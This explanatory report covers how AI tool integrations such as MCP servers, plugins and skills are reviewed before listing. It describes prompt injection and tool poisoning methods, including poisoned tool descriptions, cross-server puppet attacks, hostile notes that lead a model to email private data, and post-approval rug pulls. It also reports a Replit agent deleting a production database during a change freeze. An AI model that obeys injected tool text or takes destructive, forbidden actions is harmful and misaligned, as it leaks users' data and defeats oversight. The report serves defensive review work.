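# Reviewing plugins and tool integrations before they ship with AI models

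## What is a tool integration, and how can it cause harm?

A tool integration is software that lets an AI model call an outside service. A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot look up a flight, open a mailbox or change a row in a database. An integration turns part of the model's text into a request that another computer carries out, and returns the result to the model. Tool integrations are also called plugins, connectors, apps or tool servers.

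Outside companies and individuals write many of these integrations, and the firms that run the AI products have no prior reason to trust these developers. Several of these firms therefore require each integration to pass a set of checks, called a pre-publication review, before they list it for users. How much a review can catch depends on where the harm arises, and harm can arise at several points in a single tool call.

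### One tool call, step by step

In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI products to tools. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) call it the de facto standard in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to the protocol. MCP involves three pieces of software. The host application is the product the model runs in, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and it passes on the model's tool calls. The MCP server is the program that offers the tools. The client runs inside the host and handles the connection to a server. Under the protocol's architecture, each server has its own client, and the clients keep the servers apart from one another (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

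Suppose a company publishes a small integration for its note-taking service. The company runs the server on its own machines, users sign in with their notes account, and the integration has three tools.

| Tool | Tool description | Arguments | Result | Changes anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | Finds the user's notes that contain the given words | Words to look for | Titles and ID numbers of matching notes | No |
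| `read_note` | Returns the full text of one note | A note's ID number | The text of the note | No |
| `share_note` | Emails a copy of one note to one person | A note's ID number and an email address | A confirmation | Yes |

Users of the service can also receive notes from other people, and searches return those notes too. A user asks the assistant to find the plumber's quote in her notes and email it to her sister, whose address she provides.

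The exchange starts before she types anything. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server replies with an entry for each. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, lists what each entry contains: a name, a tool description (the text from which the model learns what the tool does and when to call it), a schema for the arguments it accepts, and optional annotations, such as a label that marks the tool as read-only. The integration developer writes all of it. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This precaution is needed because nothing in the format stops a developer from putting a read-only label on a tool that deletes files.

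The host then copies the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The context also includes the conversation so far and the user's latest request. The notes integration adds a few lines to it. Shen and colleagues stress that the protocol includes no check on those lines. The tool's description is free text, and so are the descriptions that the schema can hold for each argument. The user may never read them in full, because the host's interface shows a simplified version while the model gets everything, as Song, Shen and colleagues observed in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025).

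Next the model picks a tool by matching the request against the descriptions, and writes a structured call, here `search_notes` with the words "plumber quote". The choice depends mostly on how the descriptions are worded, not on a fixed rule in a program. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT's integrations, warned that a model may read a description too broadly or too narrowly. The model also fills in the arguments, so it determines how much of the user's information leaves the host.

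At this point the host may or may not ask for consent. MCP's maintainers recommend that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that hosts should show the arguments before sending them so that private data does not leak. The specification uses "should" for these recommendations, not "must", and each host designs its own interface. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a range of settings. On the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. On the next, it reads freely and asks before it changes anything, so the user in the example would see a prompt for `share_note` and none for the two tools before it. A third setting lets low-risk actions through; OpenAI counts sending a message and sharing sensitive information among the actions that may need a closer look. The loosest setting removes the prompts for supported actions, and OpenAI leaves it out of the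 standard account-wide menu because of the risk. Where a prompt does appear, it describes the app and the proposed action, which is enough to spot a wrong email address but less help in understanding why the model proposed the action.

Servers can also request confirmation from the user. In the version of the standard that the Model Context Protocol (2026) released in July, a server can respond to a call with a question, and the client repeats the call once it has the user's reply. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before a query that would delete data. But the integration developer has to add this safeguard, and a dishonest developer would leave it out.

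Once the server receives the call, it checks the arguments, looks in its database and perhaps contacts another company's service. MCP's rules require the server to validate inputs, control access and sanitize its outputs, but the host receives only the reply, which doesn't show whether the server did any of this.

The result then goes into the model's context, next to the user's request and the tool descriptions. In the example, it is a list of two titles with their ID numbers. The model reads the list, calls `read_note` to make sure it has the right note, reads that result, and calls `share_note`. One sentence from the user has led to three calls, and each call after the first depends on text that an earlier call returned. Shen and colleagues consider it a basic weakness that the protocol does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and that a model cannot reliably tell fetched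 text from a command it should obey. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. Error messages also enter the context, since hosts should pass them to the model so that it can correct a faulty call.

### Plugins, MCP servers and skills

Companies use different names for tool integrations. Anthropic shows an MCP server to its users as a "connector", and OpenAI has called the same kind of connection an "app". Three things are still worth distinguishing, because a reviewer has to examine each differently.

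An MCP server is a running program whose tools have names and defined arguments. Each call to a tool sends and returns data that can be recorded. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. A skill for the notes service might explain how to turn a week of meeting notes into a one-page summary, and it need not connect to anything. A plugin is a package that can bundle MCP connections, skills or both. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* includes other parts, such as interactive views and forms, but connections and skills are the main ones.

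Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, argues in a whitepaper that skills are harder to oversee than tools. According to Help Net Security's article on the whitepaper, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, a defender can watch a tool's parameters and responses and match them to known actions. With a skill, the defender can see that it loaded and that the agent later deleted a file, but can only guess whether the skill caused the deletion. Oversight is easier before release, because a reviewer can read the whole skill. But the reviewer can't tell from the text how a model will apply the instructions in the middle of a long conversation.

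Where an MCP server runs matters at least as much. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's own device and exchange messages with the host there, from remote servers, which run on the publisher's infrastructure and respond over the web. A local server typically serves one client, while a remote server serves many. Anthropic's orientation page for developers, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommends local servers for desktop tools and remote servers for web services.

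Local and remote servers pose nearly opposite problems for reviewers. A local server's code has to reach the user's machine, so a reviewer can usually get it too. But the server then runs beside the user's private files, and Song and colleagues demonstrated attacks on such files. A remote server, such as the one in the notes example, never accesses the user's disk by itself, but its code stays with the publisher. Unless the publisher hands over the source, a reviewer can only send the server requests and study the replies.

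### Who takes part

The model provider trains the model and usually runs the host application. The integration developer, which is the notes company in the example, writes and publishes the integration. An application developer builds a product by combining a model with integrations, often ones made by others. For example, a firm that sells an assistant to estate agents might build it on another company's model and connect it to the notes integration, a calendar and an email service. Both kinds of developer are downstream developers, because they build on a model that someone else made. The reviewer decides whether an integration is fit to list or use, and may work for the model provider, a marketplace or a customer, or as an outside auditor. The user installs the integration, signs in and makes requests. In a workplace, an administrator often installs the integration for everybody.

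One company can hold several of these roles. When Iqbal and colleagues described the division of labour for ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI was model provider, host and reviewer. It examined the integrations, listed them, started them when a user's request called for it, and carried nearly all the messages between the user and the outside service. The integration developers wrote the software, hosted it on their own servers and could update it there. Users chose what to install. There was no application developer in that scheme. Adding one puts another company between the reviewers of an integration and the people exposed to it.

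### A short history

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 of them that summer. OpenAI then introduced custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services in a similar way, and shut the original plugins down in April 2024, according to Coursera's guide to them. MCP followed in November 2024. Its designers first had in mind a single desktop application talking to a program on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body to which Anthropic later donated the standard. Over the next two years, model providers increasingly set up directories, their own lists of integrations they had checked in some way. OpenAI released apps for ChatGPT in October 2025 and opened submissions and a directory to outside developers that December, as it announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*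 (2025). Anthropic keeps a Connectors Directory for MCP servers. OpenAI revived the word "plugin" in March 2026 for packages of skills and connections in Codex, its coding agent, and in July it merged the apps and the Codex plugins under that name, as the MCP company Alpic reported at the time. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, and *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard date. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its maintainers.

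### How an integration does harm

A reviewer should know about eight ways an integration can cause harm. Some are much more visible than others on the day of the review.

Excessive permissions are the most visible fault. The notes integration would have them if its sign-in screen asked for access to the user's whole cloud drive, when its three tools need only the notes. A reviewer can compare the permissions with the tools before release, and needs only a fair idea of what the product is for. This check matters because permissions limit the damage from every other fault, including a mistake by the model. Help Net Security reports that a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze on changes, apparently with no attacker involved.

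Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or output. For example, the description of `search_notes` could start with an accurate line and then instruct the model to hand over private data with each search. Song and colleagues also describe a cross-server variant, which they call a puppet attack. The user has installed a trustworthy integration and a malicious one, and the malicious one's description changes how the model uses the trustworthy one's tools. Clients keep the two servers separate, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the model reads both descriptions in the same context.

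Song and colleagues tested three kinds of attack, including poisoned descriptions and puppet attacks, making 30 attempts with each kind against five leading models of the time. The attacks succeeded in about 66 percent of cases on average, and the models seldom refused. Because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and the models date from 2025 at the latest, the figure shows that such attacks can work, but not how often users of today's products would encounter them or fall victim to them. When 20 participants were shown a mock marketplace with four malicious servers and eight harmless ones, they consistently had trouble identifying the malicious ones. A reviewer is better placed to spot poisoned descriptions before release, provided that they read the full text, including the notes on each argument, and not just the short version on the listing page. However, a reviewer will see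 poisoned output only if the server happens to produce it during a test.

Whether a reviewer can detect malicious code depends on where the server runs. Suppose `read_note` returns the right text but also secretly sends a copy to an address the user doesn't know. If the server is local, a competent reviewer could find the extra line by reading the source, though this takes longer if the line is in one of the outside packages the server uses. If the server is remote, like the notes company's, the reviewer sees only the correct note and has no sign that a copy was sent elsewhere.

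Honest developers can also cause harm through ordinary security flaws. The notes server might check that a caller has signed in but not that the caller owns the note, in which case anyone with an account could read other people's notes by trying ID numbers. A reviewer with two test accounts would catch this within minutes. Under MCP's guidance for developers, which addresses a similar mistake, a server should check the caller's authority each time a call refers to something stored on it, because knowing an item's identifier doesn't prove that the caller is allowed to use it. The software around a server can also have flaws, and Shen and colleagues cite a critical one in mcp-remote, a package that connects clients to remote servers. It allowed a malicious server to use the sign-in procedure to run commands on the user's computer, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developers' set-ups.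 Security testers have looked for such flaws in web software for decades, and the same methods work on tool integrations before release. Testing finds many flaws but can't prove that none remain.

A tool may also behave differently from its description without hidden code or a break-in. `share_note` would do so if it were described as emailing a note to one person but posted it on a public web page instead. The cause can be bad faith, but it can equally be a bug or a vague description, and Iqbal and colleagues noted that the risks they found in ChatGPT's plugins might not be deliberate. A reviewer can catch this kind of mismatch by running the tool and checking what changed in the account. But tests only sample behaviour, and a server might act differently for another kind of account or after a certain date. MCP also legitimately allows a server to offer different tools to different callers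 according to their permissions, so a reviewer with a basic test account may never see the tools that a paying customer gets.

The remaining kinds of harm come partly or wholly from things that do not yet exist at the time of the review, or that exist outside the material being reviewed.

A tool can work as designed and still cause harm by fetching hostile content. Suppose a stranger sends the user a note containing instructions aimed at the model. `read_note` returns the text, and the model mistakes it for a request and uses `share_note` to send the stranger the user's other notes. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, it took data from private repositories and leaked it. Help Net Security recounts another case, involving Salesforce,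 a maker of customer databases. An attacker submitted text through a web form, and it sat in a customer record until an employee asked the company's AI agent to process it. The agent then leaked sensitive records. Reviewers can't inspect messages that haven't been written yet, but they can establish beforehand that a tool returns text from strangers, and which other tools the model could reach after reading it.

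Tools that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Noma's whitepaper says a leak becomes possible when a set of tools combines three ingredients, which are input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data and a way to send something out. Among the popular MCP servers it examined, half of those that could communicate externally also had the other two. Noma sells a remedy and may define "sensitive" broadly, so that figure may be too high, but even the small notes integration has all three ingredients. Strangers' notes are untrusted input, the user's own notes are sensitive, and `share_note` sends things out. A reviewer who looks at the three tools together can see this before release. Without `share_note`, the integration looks safe by itself, but a user who installs another publisher's email tool beside it restores the third ingredient. The reviewer of the notes integration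 doesn't know what else people will install, whereas an application developer who fixes the set of tools in advance does, and could test them together.

The last risk is post-approval change, meaning any change to an integration after the review. People often call it a rug pull when it is deliberate and harmful. For example, the notes company could pass every check in March, then alter `share_note` in April so that an advertiser gets a copy of each note. Because the change comes after the review, only a later check can find it. MCP allows for such changes, since a server's list of tools may vary over time and a remote publisher can rewrite the code behind an unchanged list at any time. According to Song and colleagues, two common ways of launching local servers can also fetch a fresh copy of the software at every start, so the code that runs may differ from the code that was reviewed. Skills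 are less prone to this, according to Noma, because most are static files that change only when somebody updates them by hand.

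## What do model companies check before they list an integration?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish their rules and procedure for admitting outside integrations to their directories. Both companies examine the text that the model will read, and in many cases they also test the tools. But when an integration runs on its publisher's machines, neither company describes a step where anyone reads the server's code. The notes company would have to pass both procedures to reach users of both ChatGPT and Claude, and the two have rather different requirements.

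### OpenAI's process

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* set out a process that starts with verifying the publisher's identity. The notes company has to verify its business identity, while a lone developer can verify a personal one, and the directory then shows the verified name. OpenAI rejects submissions under an unverified name, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. Verification makes it harder for a stranger to pose as the notes company and gives OpenAI a known party to deal with if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the company writes careful code.

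The company then uploads a ZIP file with the listing text, an icon, any skills and the web address of its MCP server, which stays where it is. OpenAI checks the package for structural errors, and checks that the links in the listing work and identify the same publisher. Every bundled skill also has to pass a safety and security scan, which could take up to two hours, according to OpenAI's July 2026 list of submission errors. OpenAI does not accept lifecycle hooks, which are components that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. If a plugin depends on hooks, its users have to install it by hand.

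The company must next prove that it controls the server's domain. OpenAI's portal issues a token, the company places it at a set address on that domain or an eligible parent domain, and OpenAI checks for it there. A developer who only knows the address of someone else's server can't do this.

OpenAI then connects to the live server and scans its tools. The scan imports what the server would send to any host, including the tools' names, descriptions, schemas and annotations, as well as the server's general instructions. OpenAI stores this material with the draft and sends the stored copy to review. Any poisoned description would therefore be in the full text the reviewer receives.

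For the review, the notes company must supply a test account with sample data that works without a text-message code or any other extra step. It must also write five positive test cases, each with a user's request, the tools that should run and the expected result, and three negative ones, in which the plugin should not act. OpenAI illustrates the format with an imaginary notes plugin, whose negative cases are requests to transfer $100, to delete all the user's notes, and to show notes from a workspace that the user cannot access. Finally, the company submits a video of the test cases, release notes and a set of policy attestations.

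The developer writes all eight cases, so they mainly show that the tools can do what the listing describes. The workspace example may not test the server's security, because the request goes to the model first, and the model may decline it or find no suitable tool before anything reaches the server. Testing the server's own protection would require a direct call and a second account, but OpenAI's list of required materials includes only one account.

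OpenAI says that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", but does not promise that a person will examine every submission. It says it commonly rejects submissions because reviewers could not sign in, a test case gave the wrong result, an annotation did not match what the tool does, or a tool returned personal data that the privacy policy does not mention. The last check is the closest to security work, because someone or something has to read the tool's actual replies, including nested fields and leftover debugging output.

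Only some automated findings block a submission. These include structural errors, a failed connection, an incomplete set-up, missing test cases and a skill scan that has not finished successfully. The developer can send other findings to the review team to judge. OpenAI does not publish a full list of the findings that block a submission, so it is unclear how suspicious a tool description must be before the portal blocks it. Leaving doubtful cases to reviewers is sensible if the scanners raise false alarms, but it makes the result depend on how much time the reviewers have.

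OpenAI emails its decision to the developer, who can appeal by replying with reasons. After approval, the developer chooses when to publish, and from then on OpenAI rescans the server's tools daily.

A plugin that contains only skills goes through a shorter review, which requires no test cases or video. OpenAI checks the plugin's metadata and scans its skills, and its *Plugin guidelines* say that further eligibility requirements may apply but don't describe them. Requiring less evidence of how these plugins function is a weak point, given Noma's warning that skills are hard to oversee in use.

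### Anthropic's process for remote servers

Anthropic accepts remote MCP servers, which it calls connectors, through a ten-step form open to anyone on a paid Claude plan. The notes company enters its server's address, and the portal imports the tools and flags any that lack a title or annotations. The company then fills in the listing, names a contact, explains how users sign in, answers questions about data and confirms that it has run every tool itself. Finally, it ticks seven acknowledgements on matters such as prompt injection, financial transactions and the collection of conversation data, according to Anthropic's instructions to developers.

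Anthropic automatically scans submissions for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists them with the label "Community". A person also reviews some submissions, but the default route does not require human review.

A Community connector may later move up to the label "Verified". Anthropic may choose connectors it has flagged as highly useful to Claude's users for a slower review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. Developers cannot apply for this review. An automated process picks the candidates, and the stated criterion is usefulness, not risk. A good argument for putting useful connectors first is that a fault in a popular one affects more people. But a connector with a few hundred users and permission to send their email could keep the Community label indefinitely without anyone at Anthropic having called its tools.

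Anthropic requires the closer review for certain features. A connector that uses a different web address for each customer needs the Verified label to be published, and one with an interactive interface needs it to embed websites in Claude. Ordinary tools, including those that change or delete data, work the same under both labels.

Anthropic's instructions differ on test accounts. Its review criteria and general directory policy require credentials to a fully populated account with every submission. On the newer form, Anthropic tells developers to keep credentials out of the portal. It adds that a reviewer will ask for access by email if the listing goes to Verified review. If the form reflects current practice, Anthropic can read the tool list of a Community connector that requires sign-in, but probably has no account in which to try the tools.

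### Anthropic's process for plugins

A plugin goes through a different and stricter procedure because Anthropic can read its files. The developer links a GitHub folder in the portal and connects an account with write access to the repository, so Anthropic can check that the submitter has a right to it. The folder may include a local MCP server. Anthropic no longer accepts local servers as separate listings, so they can now enter the directory only as part of a plugin.

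Anthropic validates each version against the directory's rules and runs a security scan on it. A version can pass, fail, or wait for a reviewer to read it and decide. When a version fails the security scan, the portal may show the category of the problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination. By default, a version that passes goes live only after the developer asks for publication and an Anthropic reviewer publishes it. A reviewer can allow later versions of a particular plugin to go live once they pass the scan. Developers can appeal each refusal or rejection once.

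If the notes company packaged a skill and a small local program as a plugin, Anthropic would scan the files and a person would normally handle the release. If the company instead put the same program on its own server and submitted it as a connector, the program could enter the directory after an automated scan of what it declares, even though this version might handle far more people's notes. The depth of the check here depends mainly on which files Anthropic can get, and very little on how much harm the software could do.

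### The rules, and what they are for

The two companies' rules for tools overlap heavily. Most of them follow from how a tool call works.

**Separate tools for reading and writing.** Anthropic rejects any tool that can both fetch and change data, such as a catch-all request tool in which an argument selects the operation, even if the description explains which operations are safe. The developer has to split it, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. This is because a label applies to a whole tool, so with a mixed tool Claude would have to either ask for the user's consent before every harmless search or allow deletions without asking. OpenAI also requires a separate tool for each operation, and forbids a generic tool that fetches its list of operations later, because reviewers would never see those operations individually.

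**Accurate annotations.** Every tool in Anthropic's directory needs a title and a label that marks it as read-only or destructive. Anthropic says Claude can run a read-only tool without asking each time but always asks before running a destructive one, so safety depends on how well someone has checked the labels. If the notes company labeled `share_note` read-only, the user might not see the prompt that would have shown her the wrong email address. A scan can catch a label that contradicts a tool's name or description, but it will miss the error if the description also omits the change the tool makes.

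OpenAI asks for three labels and defines them in more detail than Anthropic does. Under OpenAI's guidelines, `share_note` is not read-only. It is destructive because nobody can take back a sent email, and "open-world" because it can send to any address. Anthropic uses its destructive label only for tools that "modify or delete data", which describes sending an email less clearly.

However, the open-world label covers only where a tool connects. Guarding against prompt injection also requires information about who wrote the text a tool returns. OpenAI lets developers switch the label off for a tool that stays within one private account. `read_note` meets that condition, but it can return a note that a stranger wrote.

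OpenAI has changed how much evidence it asks for on these labels. Its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a forum post for developers, announced that developers would have to explain every label, to prevent avoidable rejections. The error list of July 2026 still treated a missing explanation as a blocking error. By October, OpenAI had dropped the requirement, and developers now explain a label only when appealing against an automated finding, although OpenAI's November instructions for remote servers still refer to the explanations. The change saves honest developers work, but it also removes a written statement that a reviewer could compare with the tool's behaviour.

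**Tool descriptions** must state precisely what the tool does and when the model should use it, and they must match what the tool really does. If the notes company described `search_notes` as the place to look for anything the user wants to know, the model would send it requests unrelated to notes, including any private details in them. OpenAI forbids descriptions that invite such broad use, as well as promotional tool names such as `best` or `pick_me`. If a tool accepts free-form requests to another service, Anthropic also requires the description to name that service's interface or link to its documentation, because otherwise neither the model nor the reviewer can tell what the tool might reach.

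Anthropic lets a tool's description tell Claude what the tool does, but not how to behave. It rejects descriptions that tell Claude to call other software the user didn't ask for, that interfere with other tools, that try to override system instructions, that promote products or that contain hidden or encoded text. OpenAI has similar prohibitions, and a "fair play" rule against text that steers the model towards one plugin over another. These rules are the directories' main defence against tool poisoning, and the ban on interfering with other tools covers the puppet attacks that Song and colleagues demonstrated.

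Applying the rule takes judgement, since any useful description influences the model. The notes company can reasonably write "Use this before `read_note`" about its own search tool, but the instruction would be suspect if it named another company's tool. Anthropic also forbids a connector from directing Claude to fetch behavioural instructions from somewhere else. Without this ban, a connector could pass a review of its text and later bring in instructions that the reviewer never saw.

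**Collecting no more data than necessary.** Anthropic's Software Directory Policy (2026), dated April 15, prohibits software from extracting data from Claude's memory, past chats or the user's files, and from collecting extra conversation data even for logging. OpenAI forbids tools from asking for the whole conversation and plugins from collecting payment-card data, protected health information, government identifiers and passwords. A schema makes part of this easy to check, because a reviewer would see at once if `search_notes` had an argument for "recent messages". The schema doesn't show what the developer does with the search words after they reach its server, so for that the reviewer has only the privacy policy. When OpenAI first opened its directory to outside developers, it said that ChatGPT would show users this policy when they connect an app.

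OpenAI also tells developers to request only the permissions the plugin needs. Anthropic's checklist for connectors does not include this instruction, but Anthropic advises users to look carefully at the permissions when they sign in.

**Model companies check who owns the service behind the tool.** A connector must call its publisher's own service or one that the publisher has permission to pass requests to, and OpenAI refuses plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to somebody else's service. Suppose a stranger offered an integration for the notes company's product. Every note that a user opened would pass through the stranger's server, and the notes company could neither see the problem nor fix it. On Anthropic's form, the developer states whether the service is its own, a partner's that it uses with permission, or a third party's that it doesn't control. Anthropic says that the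 server's domain should match the service, but it requires no proof of domain ownership. OpenAI's token is stronger evidence about the server that the host connects to, but it can't show whether that server has permission to use another company's service.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's directory accepts integrations that transfer money or cryptocurrency, and OpenAI also excludes those that make investment trades. OpenAI lists such transfers among high-risk services, while Anthropic says it may revisit its restriction as the product develops. The companies probably restrict transfers because payments are hard to reverse. A model that misreads a request, or follows instructions in a malicious note, could do far more damage with access to a bank account than with a search tool. Excluding the whole category also means the companies don't have to judge whether each payment tool has adequate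 safeguards. As a partial exception, OpenAI lets plugins sell physical goods, but the buyer normally completes the purchase on the seller's website.

Many other rules have little to do with safety. OpenAI prohibits selling digital subscriptions through plugins, Anthropic does not accept general image generators, and both exclude advertising. OpenAI's portal also checks whether a plugin's brand colour stands out against a white background. A directory's rules therefore cover security, product quality and commercial policy, and a listing does not show how much attention each received.

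### The procedures side by side

| | OpenAI plugin with a remote server | Anthropic Community connector | Anthropic Verified connector | Anthropic plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Automated scans, then the review team | An automated scan; a person in some cases | An automated scan, then human reviewers | Automated scans; a reviewer for held versions and, by default, for each release |
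| What the checker runs | The developer's test cases, in a test account | No tool test by default | A functional test of each tool | Validation and a security scan of the files |
| Proof of control | A token on the server's domain | None | None | Permission to change the GitHub repository |
| What rests on the developer's word | Policy attestations; how the server handles data | Ownership of the service; the developer's own tests; data handling | Ownership of the service; data handling | Answers about data handling; four acknowledgements |
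| What source code the company sees | The skills in the package, but not the server | None | None | The plugin's folder, but not the remote servers it connects to |

OpenAI asks for more before it lists a remote server than Anthropic does for a Community connector. The comparison with a Verified connector is less clear-cut. For a Verified connector, Anthropic's reviewers test every tool, whereas OpenAI requires eight test cases, chosen by the developer, however many tools the server has. OpenAI says it keeps the tool definitions but not a copy of the server's implementation.

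### Why a listing is not a security audit

A security auditor looks for ways an integration could fail or be abused. For the notes service, an auditor might read the code, use one customer's sign-in to request another customer's notes, and trace where each note goes after the server fetches it. The directories mostly check whether an integration's declarations follow the rules and whether its tools work, so a `read_note` tool with hidden code that copies notes could pass both checks.

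According to Anthropic, the Verified label means that the company tested the tools for quality and compatibility and that the connector met the policy at the time of review, but the review "isn't a security audit". In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", and its *Connectors directory* listed security, reliability and compatibility as review criteria. It is unclear from the change in wording whether reviewers stopped looking for security flaws or Anthropic withdrew a claim that had always been too strong. Either way, anyone who chose a connector because of the older wording may believe it was reviewed more thoroughly than Anthropic now claims.

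The Community label gives users less assurance. It means that an outside developer built the connector and that Anthropic screened it before listing it, but not that anyone at Anthropic used the tools, saw the code or confirmed who owns the service behind them. Before the user connects, Claude shows a reminder that the connector has not had an in-depth review. Individual listings can also carry warnings. Anthropic's *Black Duck Security Scanner*, the directory entry for a tool that looks for weaknesses in code, includes a warning that Anthropic cannot verify that tools will work as intended or that they won't change. According to the entry, the tool also sends the user's source code for analysis to Black Duck's servers, where Anthropic has no control over it.

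Other signals work against these warnings. A Community connector appears in Anthropic's official directory, and once connected it has the same access as a Verified one. Anthropic also makes every directory entry eligible for recommendation during a chat when it seems relevant to the user's task. A user who accepts such a suggestion may reasonably take it as an endorsement. The suggestion also gives the user less information than the mock marketplace page that Song and colleagues showed their participants.

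Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a separate security check, but it doesn't cover MCP servers. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a service in which Claude examines third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them. Most scans take one or two minutes and return "pass", "warn" or "fail". Users can still use an item with a warning once they acknowledge it, but a failed item is blocked unless an owner or another authorised person overrides the result. The service looks for software built to misuse its access. Anthropic cautions that a pass is no guarantee, and that the scan won't catch a skill that does something unintended without being malicious. The service doesn't run for organisations with certain privacy arrangements, including those set up for US health-data law, so a hospital with that configuration would have to do this part of the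 checking itself.

The directory reviews are still useful. A scan of the full text can catch a poisoned description, a broken tool may fail its test case, and a developer with a verified name has something to lose by misbehaving. All three checks rely on what the developer shows the reviewer, so they work better against carelessness and crude attacks than against a publisher who deliberately hides what its server does.

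### Review times and rejection rates

Neither company's review documentation gives a rejection rate, a typical review time or the number of reviewers. OpenAI says that timelines vary, declines to estimate them even for updates, and asks developers not to request faster reviews. In April 2026, when Anthropic still described a single review process for everyone, it said that listings were free, that it had no expedited track, and that review times varied with the length of the queue. The companies give durations only for automated scans, which take at most two hours for OpenAI's skill scans and a minute or two for Anthropic's Enterprise scans.

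Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how strict either review is. A rejection rate alone would not be enough, because a high rate could come from expired test passwords as easily as from dangerous tools. The number of rejections for each cause and the share of Community connectors that a person has ever examined would be more informative.

The little evidence on waiting times comes from developers. In the forum thread *Issues publishing plugin*, a developer told Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, that a plugin had been public in its directory for about a month but its status was still "Verification requested". This is only one complaint, but it shows that Cursor, too, can publish a plugin before verifying it.

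## What do open registries and marketplaces check?

The notes company can reach users without approval from OpenAI or Anthropic by adding its server to an open registry or marketplace, a public list that accepts entries from almost anyone. Users then copy the settings from the list into a host application such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six of these lists in June and July 2025, though some entries point to the same software.

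Most open registries and marketplaces check much less than the two directories do. How much they could check depends on whether they store a short record of each integration, a link to its code, or the files themselves.

### Names, links and files

The official MCP registry stores only metadata. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), a publisher adds an entry by writing a short file that describes the server, signing in through GitHub and uploading the file with a command-line tool. To use a name based on a web domain, such as `com.microsoft`, the publisher must also add a text record to the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

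This is good evidence of who controls a name, and it would stop an impostor from listing a server under the notes company's domain. But the registry doesn't hold or scan the program. According to Singh and colleagues, it relies for code security on the sites where developers publish the software, such as npm and PyPI. Those sites also accept packages from almost anyone, so they may provide little security. A remote server may have no public package.

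Proof of control also doesn't help a user who picks the wrong name. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an added `-mcp`, `-mcp-server` or similar. In about 81 percent of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these maintainers probably built tools for the same service independently and weren't impersonating anyone. Still, a user who finds three packages named after the notes company has to work out which, if any, the company wrote.

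An index lists a name, a description and a link for each entry but doesn't host the files. MCP.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP mostly work this way, and 99 percent of the servers Li and Gao collected from them were in public GitHub repositories. The operator of an index could therefore read the source code of most entries, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do for a remote server.

There was little sign that the marketplaces' operators checked their listings. On MCP.so, 6.75 percent of the links were broken, and outsiders could have claimed some of the abandoned addresses. On MCP Store, about one entry in ten had no README, the file that normally explains setup. Nine of the 5,659 sample settings that developers had submitted to MCP.so, and that the site displayed, contained a GitHub access token. Five of the tokens still worked in July 2025, so anyone who copied one might have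 been able to rewrite that developer's server. Li and Gao reported the leak to MCP.so and got no reply, but when they looked again they found only one token, which had expired.

A marketplace that hosts the files can scan everything it stores and give users the same version it scanned. This works well for skills, because a skill is a folder of files, but the operator can't vouch for anything the skill downloads later.

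Some sites do not fit a single design. Li and Gao describe Smithery as a registry that hosts its servers' files, but Song and colleagues found that submitters mainly had to provide a name and a GitHub address, and that Smithery did not store the code. Both groups studied it in mid-2025, so it may have offered both options. MCP.so and MCP Store also host some servers.

| Design | Example | What the operator can vouch for | What the operator can't vouch for |
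|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of metadata | The official MCP registry | The publisher controls the account or domain behind the name | What the code does |
| Index of links | Pulse MCP | The link led to a repository on the day of the check | That the code is safe, or that a remote server runs the same code |
| Marketplace that hosts and scans files | ClawHub | A scanner found nothing wrong in the stored files | Software that the files download later, and how a model will use the instructions |

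### What three marketplaces accepted in 2025

Song and colleagues tested the checks by submitting their own server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which listed about 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers at the time. The server had a single weather tool, which called a hidden, harmless function that stood in for malicious code. The README said that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how. All three sites accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". Smithery had a "scanned" label for servers that automated tools had inspected, and MCP.so had no security labels.

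The result is strong evidence that nobody at the three sites read the documentation before listing the server, because one reading would have been enough to reject the server. It is weaker evidence about their code scanners, since the hidden function contained nothing harmful for a scanner to find. Glama's label was correct in a narrow sense. Working malware would have tested the scanners better, but it would have put real users at risk. The test also covered only one server, and the three sites may have tightened their checks since.

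OX Security, which sells security products, reports a similar result from more sites. It says nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server with no review, and only the registry GitHub manages blocked it. That leaves one marketplace unaccounted for.

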